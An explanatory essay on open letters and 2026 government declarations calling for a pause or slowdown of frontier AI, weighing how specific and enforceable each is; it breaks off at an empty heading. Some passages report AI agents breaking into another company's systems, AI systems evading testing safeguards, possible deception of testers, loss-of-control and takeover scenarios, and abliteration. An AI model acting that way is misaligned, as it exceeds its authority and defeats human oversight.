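# International statements calling for a pause or slowdown of frontier AI: can they be made specific and enforced?

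## What have the statements on restraining AI asked for?

Since March 2023, scientists, public figures and campaign groups have published short statements calling for restraint in developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their demands range from a six-month pause to an open-ended ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. None of the statements is binding. Supporters see them as a first step towards binding rules, while critics think they are too vague ever to become rules. Whether they could become rules depends partly on their wording, which varies considerably.

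### Models, compute and self-improvement

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training a leading model takes weeks or months. People then use the model, for instance through a chatbot, and each use costs a tiny fraction of what the training cost. A rule against training new models therefore does not affect models already in use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is not one now.

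Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers run these operations on AI chips, specialised processors that do many calculations at once. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for the job, and 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days. Training at the frontier takes a great deal of expensive hardware in a few places, which is why people looking for something that a rule could count so often settle on compute.

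Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do a large share of the work of building their more capable successors. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes it more briefly as "AI that can build itself". The worry is that if each generation of AI helps to produce the next one sooner, people will have less time to test each system before a stronger one replaces it.

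### Letters, declarations and treaties

An open letter is a text that private people or organisations publish and invite others to sign. Signers who later act against it break no rule and risk only their reputations. A political declaration comes from governments, but they take on no legal duty by signing it. A treaty is binding under international law, but only on the states that join it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), one of the open letters discussed below, cites precedents that differ widely in how they are enforced. The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning set out a norm but created no body to verify compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created a verification body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. A treaty can also be binding without limiting AI capabilities. The Council of Europe's Framework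 Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

All five texts here are open letters in this sense, even those whose organisers call them something else. The political declarations that governments signed in 2026 are a separate matter.

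### A pause and a warning, 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first of these statements in late March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

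Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a pause in AI development in general. In support of the pause, they cited OpenAI's own statement that developers of the most advanced systems might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had arrived.

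Kahn (2023), reporting for *Fortune* on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The Future of Life Institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. These totals measure support only roughly, since anyone can add a name online. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch, and that some real signers had later hedged. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the text with advice from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups,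 and everyone else first saw it when asked to sign.

Within days people were asking what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The organisers replied that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. In principle, that is close to a workable rule, which would forbid any run using more compute than GPT-4's and require the few companies able to attempt one to open their records. But OpenAI had left GPT-4's training compute out of its technical report, so outsiders would have had to estimate the threshold or persuade the company to disclose it. The organisers also conceded that the coordination they wanted would take longer than six months.

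The laboratories did not pause. Wikipedia's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* describes companies speeding up and investing vast sums in infrastructure, and by July 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. The letter did have some political effect. According to its organisers, UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, used it to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics. Whether it helped its own cause is less clear. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says he declined to sign the letter but was at first glad it existed, a reaction he later called a mistake. He writes that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023. This is one close observer's impression, and it can't be tested because we don't know what would have happened without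 the letter.

The next statement, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was a single sentence. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Meta's leaders did not sign. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is short but reliable.

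The sentence contains no demand on anyone in particular. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without changing anything their companies were doing, which surely helps to explain why they signed. It gave later campaigners a public record that the people building the technology considered extinction a risk worth naming.

### Red lines and a ban, 2025

More than two years later, the campaigners turned to governments. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International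 Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign has since grown to more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

The campaign defines a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The signers urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but the call did not specify what the red lines should prohibit. The organisers offer examples, such as a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They endorse none of these examples and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

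Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that gap at the time. It also noted that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the call, but the chief executives who signed the 2023 sentence had not. Transformer expected little concrete action, mainly because the United States was opposed.

That forecast has been accurate so far. The organisers had outlined a plan in which states would endorse first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and a UN dialogue in Geneva would refine them in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even under this plan, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026, but the call was for a working, enforced agreement by then. The campaign's own record of its later work lists six workshops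 in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. It includes a meeting in Delhi during the Indian summit, but no endorsement by states.

Participants in the workshops kept arriving at the same six subjects: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Agreeing on the point at which a system becomes forbidden is harder than agreeing on a list of dangers, and governments have not yet done it. In late September 2026 CeSIA and The Future Society were still asking governments to open negotiations. By early December, less than four weeks before the call's deadline, governments had not concluded the kind of agreement that the call describes.

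On 22 October 2025, a month after the Red Lines launch, the Future of Life Institute made a much broader demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in".

The signers were unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Mowshowitz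 saw 32,214 signatures soon after the launch. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's website now gives 134,015.

This text is less exact than the 2023 letter, which set a minimum duration, used a publicly available model as a reference point, and specified who should stop, with governments as the fallback. The newer statement has no duration or reference model and does not specify who should impose the prohibition. It defines superintelligence only in an introductory paragraph, outside the demand itself, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), dated March 2026 on the institute's website, instead defines it as AI capable of outperforming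 all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A regulator would have to choose between these definitions, because a system that outperforms everyone at two thirds of such tasks would count under the release but not under the statement.

Signers of the 2025 statement interpreted it differently. The release has "prohibition" in its headline, yet it quotes Russell saying "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell considered it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Mowshowitz, who also signed, thought it would stop only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, and not ordinary AI work now. On that reading, the statement differs from the 2023 letter in timing as well as precision. It might have an immediate effect or none for years, depending on how close one thinks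 superintelligence is, whereas the letter would have stopped a handful of companies at once.

The newer text improves on the 2023 pause by including conditions for lifting its ban, however hard they may be to apply. The pause could have expired after six months even if nobody had finished the safety protocols. The newer text is also less dated, because nobody has yet announced a superintelligent system, whereas a limit at the level of GPT-4 would now cover models that millions of people have used for years.

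### Limits on self-improving AI, 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word, as one item in a long list of principles. It lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among its backers. That autumn, popular video creators began gathering signatures for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a two-sentence text calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

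Events had made such appeals more urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and there were fresh calls for curbs on the technology (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*). In September AI pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Later that month a UN-backed scientific panel cited the July break-in when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

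By then attention had moved to recursive self-improvement. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, recounts that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had urged limits on it until the research to make it safe exists. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings between diplomats and AI experts, issued their own statement on it. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) mainly calls for limiting recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The organisers argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap.

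This changes what an inspector would have to check. Enforcing the 2023 letter would have meant checking the size of a training run, and enforcing the 2025 statement would have meant checking the abilities of a finished or planned system. Enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement would mean checking how much of the work of designing, coding and testing the next model a company hands to its current one. The statement sets no numerical limit. The organisers write that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and that governments should use those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

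The text describes institutions in more detail than the superintelligence statement did. The signers want an independent authority with power to enforce regulation. Developers would have to show it that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only internally, which matter when the concern is AI working on its own successors. The signers also want auditors, rather than companies, to decide what to test and to be free to publish what they find. They want companies to report serious incidents swiftly and publicly, and governments to prepare a joint response that includes ways of shutting systems down.

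Four days after publication, only 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. The individuals included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, who wrote about self-improving AI long before it was practical. The organisations included the Future of Life Institute. The signers welcomed the declaration on human control of AI that a group of governments had issued the same week, and asked more governments to join it. They also called on all governments to begin negotiating "now" on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

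## How specific are the declarations that governments signed in 2026?

The declaration those signers welcomed is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued on 21 September 2026. On 9 November, a smaller group of governments and several AI companies signed a longer text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Both are political declarations, not treaties, but a text without legal force can still set out exactly what its signers will do. The two documents differ in how specific they are, and specificity sometimes varies from one paragraph to the next.

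### How to rate a commitment

In "The Concept of Legalization" (*International Organization*, 2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal proposed rating international agreements on three properties instead of sorting them into "law" and "not law". Obligation is how firmly a commitment binds the parties. Precision is how exactly the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret or apply the rules, settle disputes or make new rules.

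Each property is a matter of degree. The least precise wording is so vague that nobody could determine whether a party has complied. Delegation ranges from a body that issues and enforces binding regulations to a forum where governments negotiate.

An agreement can also score high on one property and low on another. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and very exact, but they left the two governments to settle disputes themselves. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed on principles for security in Europe, was not a treaty, but it provided that states would announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Any foreign ministry could tell whether a neighbour had done so. A declaration's lack of legal force therefore doesn't explain why it has no numbers or deadlines.

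Applied to the 2026 texts, the scheme tests precision by asking who must do what, how it is measured, and until when. It tests delegation mostly by asking who checks compliance and what happens to a party that fails, because a party that checks itself and chooses its own penalty has delegated nothing. Obligation shows mainly in the verbs. A government that "commits" to opening a hotline has made a promise, even if no court will enforce it, but one that "recognizes" the value of a hotline has only given an opinion and promised nothing. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" also matter, since the party making the promise usually decides what is appropriate.

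### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the call and promoted it during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long. The leaders first describe AI's potential and risks, then cite recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards, exploited security flaws and entered real-world systems without authorisation. In the document's firmest sentence, they state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", without specifying who is responsible for ensuring this.

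Three requests follow, one each to companies, governments and members of the UN. The leaders who signed "call for" all three, but this wording does not commit them to act. That includes the request to governments, in which they are partly addressing themselves.

The leaders want companies to have transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access". This is the closest the call comes to a rule, since it identifies who should do what, and when. But each company would write its own protocol, so the testing would be "mandatory" only because the company itself required it. The leaders do not specify which tests to run or what result should keep a model off the market. A company could release a model that did badly in testing and still have done what the leaders asked.

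The timing they chose also leaves a gap, because a check just before release can come too late for a model that does harm during development. OpenAI was still testing the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards", to share reports of serious safety incidents, and to make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Access matters to signers such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no frontier developer of their own to question. But any ministry that has already done some work on standards can say it is developing them further. The leaders also do not define a serious incident. The July break-in would surely count, but it is less clear whether a model that deceived its testers without getting out of the test would.

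The call's boldest proposal is also its most weakly worded. The leaders say UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A government could satisfy the word "explore" by holding one seminar. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a rule applies, for instance a model's success at breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. The leaders don't specify a threshold, a test or a procedure for choosing either.

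Even if governments built this institution as described, it would have modest powers. On Abbott and his colleagues' scale, setting and monitoring standards rank somewhere in the middle, and convening states ranks at the bottom. The institution would also act late, because states would meet only after someone had built a model and tests had shown that it crossed a threshold. States could get an earlier warning by setting the threshold well below the level they fear, but they would still need to agree on what to do once a model crossed it.

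A checkable version of the clause might require any developer whose model exceeds a stated score on a named test to report this to the institution within three days. The institution would have to bring states together within two weeks, and the developer could not train a more capable model until the states had decided. Diplomats would fight over every figure, and most of all over the limit on training, because it determines who benefits if the states can't agree.

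Stubb and Støre went further in their own remarks than in the text they signed. In the Finnish-language launch release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encourages UN members to act to create such international bodies, whereas the call only has them explore the idea. Støre says in the release that the development of the most advanced models has to move at a speed that lets people keep control of it, which is the closest either of them comes to asking for a slowdown. The call itself contains only a warning about speed, attributed to leading scientists and executives. Fewer governments might have signed a call that included Støre's statement.

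Sources differ on how many countries signed. The official list of 21 September has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of the names are Finnish (Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. That figure may count Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to the Slovak news agency report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

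The absences at the launch mattered more than the exact number of signatories. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* highlighted the country's absence. Most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so the request to companies came largely from governments with no direct authority over them. The European Union is the main exception, because its AI Act applies to anyone who sells models there.

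### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting Paris Call.

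This text differs from the September call mainly in that companies are parties to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI make promises in it under their own names. Its verbs are also stronger. In the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers "commit" or "are committed" to something nine times, "recognize" something four times and "acknowledge" something once. Their commitments vary a great deal.

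Policy makers, researchers and developers first promise to establish "a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on models that escape their developers' control and on misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The declaration names no one to draft the framework and sets no date for it.

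The signers also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. In a year, anyone can easily check whether the repository exists. Its contents are less certain, because the text lists test protocols and stress-test results only as things it "could" hold, and whoever has a finding will presumably decide whether it is sensitive.

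On paper, the most demanding clause is a joint commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Compliance would extend over a model's whole life, with oversight by those authorities and independent outside evaluation. The clause leaves the standards to domestic regulators rather than an international body, so strict compliance requires nothing in a country whose authorities haven't set or recognised any. The declaration also doesn't settle which country's authorities count when a company trains models in one country and sells them in many others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have their headquarters in the United States.

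The developers' own commitments, a few lines later, weaken the outside evaluation in that clause. Developers commit without qualification to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that continuing to refuse them is consistent with its existing practices. It's hard to imagine what a developer could do that would clearly break this promise.

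The promise about shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to putting in place "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment covers training and internal use, which the September call had left out. An inspector could ask to see such a mechanism work. "Pauses" appear in brackets, with restrictions and shutdowns, as examples of what the mechanism might do. But the developers have not agreed on when to use it, so a company that installed the mechanism and never used it, whatever its models did, would still be meeting the commitment.

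"Within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can't switch those copies off. The signers "acknowledge" the related risk of abliteration, a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while keeping the benefits of open models, but they don't commit to any action. Several of the signing companies, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish or distribute open-weight models.

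On internal governance, developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities and reporting lines that protect researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure, but this wording does not require them to complete one.

Policy makers recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The stated purposes are to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. Either a law that made developers pay for all such harm or one that capped what they owe would satisfy this clause.

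In the passage on incidents, the signers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and consider rapid alert systems essential. However, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which does not commit them to creating one. No clause sets a deadline for companies to report an incident or specifies who should receive the report. The EU's data protection regulation, by comparison, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it discovers a breach of personal data.

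The commitment on whistleblowers is the clearest that governments make in the document. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for employees and others who have reasonable grounds to worry about systemic risks, so that they can speak without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The commitment states who must act and what they must provide, so an outsider could check which signing countries had opened a channel. It lacks only a deadline. Staff at the large American laboratories gain little from it directly, though, because the US government made no such commitment.

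The Paris Call cites the September Call for Control as part of its groundwork but omits part of what that call contained. The Paris text has no capability thresholds and does not propose an international institution. The closest it comes to one is a possible "cooperation mechanism" for incidents. The governments at the meeting accepted a less ambitious text in exchange for firmer verbs and the companies' signatures. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) were among the first to sign in Paris.

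Official copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch copy of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries, but lists only nine companies. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and the civil-society list. Stanciuc's report, from the evening of 10 November, still gives six countries and ten companies. According to a note on the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which accounts for the extra countries but not for the missing company.

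The copies also differ by one substantive word. In the Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version does not contain the word "verification". The difference may just be left over from a draft. No legal case can be decided on the wording of the Paris Call, so the difference matters less than it would in a treaty, which has an agreed authentic text because the parties may one day argue over a single word.

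### The two texts side by side

| Question | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris Call (9 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Companies, governments and UN members, at the signers' request | The signing governments and companies themselves |
| What must they do? | Test models before release, share reports of serious incidents, explore a new institution | Build a common evaluation framework, install shutdown mechanisms, share incident information, open whistleblower channels |
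| Measured how? | By "capability thresholds" still to be chosen | By whatever standards national authorities set or recognise |
| Checked by whom? | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a future institution | National authorities, and independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| With what consequence? | States meet | None given |
| Until when? | No dates | No dates |

The Paris Call rates higher on obligation because its signers make promises of their own. It is also somewhat more precise, mostly because of its clauses on shutdown, the repository and whistleblowers. Delegation is low in both texts, although the September signers contemplated more of it. Neither group of signers asks for a pause, sets a numerical limit or names a sanction. Neither text contains the terms "superintelligence" or "recursive self-improvement", or any equivalent of the ban demanded a year earlier in the Statement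 on Superintelligence.

### What critics and defenders make of them

CeSIA, the French group that helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, quickly objected that the Paris Call is too weak to be effective. According to Stanciuc, the companies promise shutdown switches and outside testing, but "there are no shared risk limits". A shared risk limit would be a single level of danger at which every developer would have to stop.

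The Paris signers cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company undertook to define thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Because each company sets its own thresholds, one may carry on where another would stop. Shared limits would fix this, but the Paris signers did not adopt any, and they did not restate the promise to stop. On this point their text is less exact than the one it builds on, and CeSIA's objection looks right to that extent. The signers could still add limits to the common framework they promised, which is supposed to cover risk management.

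The Future of Life Institute's response to the September call was warmer. Its policy director, Brakel, said that heads of state had recognised "for the first time" that companies alone cannot manage the risks of AI. He described both the proposed institution and an offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to accept on-site inspectors as "excellent first steps". Whether this was the first such recognition is debatable, because 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU had already agreed in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that many of these risks are international and best addressed through cooperation.

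Brakel complained that the leaders had left out binding, independent oversight, immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, and public investment in hardware that could one day verify a deal between the United States and China. He also warned governments not to build "a liability shield" for the companies. The Paris clause on legal certainty, which came six weeks later, leaves open the possibility of such a shield. Aguirre, his colleague at the institute, similarly welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN that week but insisted that the urgency "requires practical solutions".

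Macron defended the Paris text in a French post, reproduced by Stanciuc, which says the meeting obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The text does cover these priorities, but the United States did not sign it, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The text also qualifies the evaluation that Macron calls independent and public with the terms "where appropriate" and "non-sensitive".

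Stubb's case for the September call was more modest. He said that countries can compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating is the right choice. As an attempt to bring governments together, the call has done fairly well. Its support grew by about half in six weeks, if the Slovak count is right, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom, all absent in September, signed the Paris text that cites it. By 2 November, according to Teraz.sk, Norway was asking the EU to concentrate on concrete results.

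## Are broad statements too vague to be useful?

The companies and governments that signed in Paris took on at least a few tasks, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence, which is a year older and has far more signers, assigns none. Its signers ask for a ban but do not say how anyone would recognise a violation or what enforcement would cost. Critics attacked these omissions almost at once. Mowshowitz collected their arguments and several replies in his October 2025 post, mostly in paraphrase.

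Dean Ball has made the fullest case against the text. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, endorsed his criticism. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, by contrast argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that the whole idea of superintelligence is confused. The text's main defender is Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He debated Ball in November 2025 on Liron Shapira's podcast, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

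### Do the signers agree on a policy?

Ball predicted that many signers had vaguer worries than Tegmark, who fears that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Tegmark agreed that their reasons varied. The former military chief Mike Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security because a machine, like a foreign power, could take over the government. People from Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders feared that workers would become economically obsolete and have to live on handouts. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

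People can support the same ban for different reasons, but those reasons would justify different bans. If a laboratory could prove that its superintelligent system would always obey human orders, that would meet Mullen's concern but not Bannon's, because an obedient system can still take everyone's job. The statement addresses this by keeping the ban in place until scientists and the public are both satisfied. The coalition can therefore agree to impose the ban and would disagree only about ending it.

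The disagreement about what kind of law the signers want is harder to excuse. In the debate, Tegmark said the law need not define superintelligence. It would set safety standards, and a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, would reject any powerful system whose developer couldn't show that it met them. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, not a ban on superintelligence. In his closing statement, he said Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual text.

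The gap between the two policies is smaller than Ball made it sound, since a licence that no developer can obtain works as a ban. But Tegmark's licence would also apply to much less capable models. One of his proposed standards is that a model must not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, and a model far short of superintelligence can fail that test. Mowshowitz signed on the understanding that the statement would not affect ordinary AI, and a signer who read it that way has not endorsed such a regulator. The critics are right that the signatures show support for stopping superintelligence but not for any particular way of stopping it.

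### Could anyone tell who was complying?

Ball called both the ban and superintelligence "quite nebulous". He argued that a ban would require a law, which would have to define superintelligence. He imagined a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would do a great deal of good without threatening anyone, yet many plausible legal definitions of superintelligence would forbid it. He suspected that in practice lawmakers would allow the next model and ban the one after that because it sounded too frightening. He had already met the definition problem with the Action Plan, which avoided the word "superintelligence" partly because the many people who wrote it could not be sure they meant the same thing by it.

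Kaplan regards intelligence as a subjective judgment, like beauty. He says no clear test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

Tegmark answered that the original idea is clear and that companies have since blurred it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who wrote about such machines in the 1950s and 1960s, meant systems that do everything better than people, including AI research and building factories. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who signed the statement, stressed that its definition covers persuasion, hacking and politics as well as mathematics and code. Ball's imagined system might fall outside that definition. Tegmark also mentioned a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and others,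 which scores AI systems against a range of human abilities. It put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to human-level general intelligence and GPT-5 at 57%. Researchers can therefore build a scale, but this one stops at human level, and a scale alone doesn't determine where to set the limit.

Kaplan's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because lawmakers regularly draw lines where nature has none. Courts enforce speed limits and age limits even though nothing happens to a car at exactly 50 kilometres an hour or to a teenager on turning eighteen. Kaplan does show that someone has to choose the line, and the signers haven't chosen one. Under the present wording, every AI company could say it was complying, and no inspector could prove otherwise. The statement therefore can't serve as a rule, but nobody has proposed using it as one, and its vagueness is only a weak objection to writing a rule later.

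Ball raised another difficulty that a better definition would not remove. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could list comparable facts about a system meant to do almost anything. Tegmark pointed to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building. But engineers can do that calculation because they know how the parts of a reactor fail, and Tegmark says nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system. For him, this is the reason not to build one. It also means that his safety standard would at first be a ban, because no company could meet it.

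### Costs that the text leaves out

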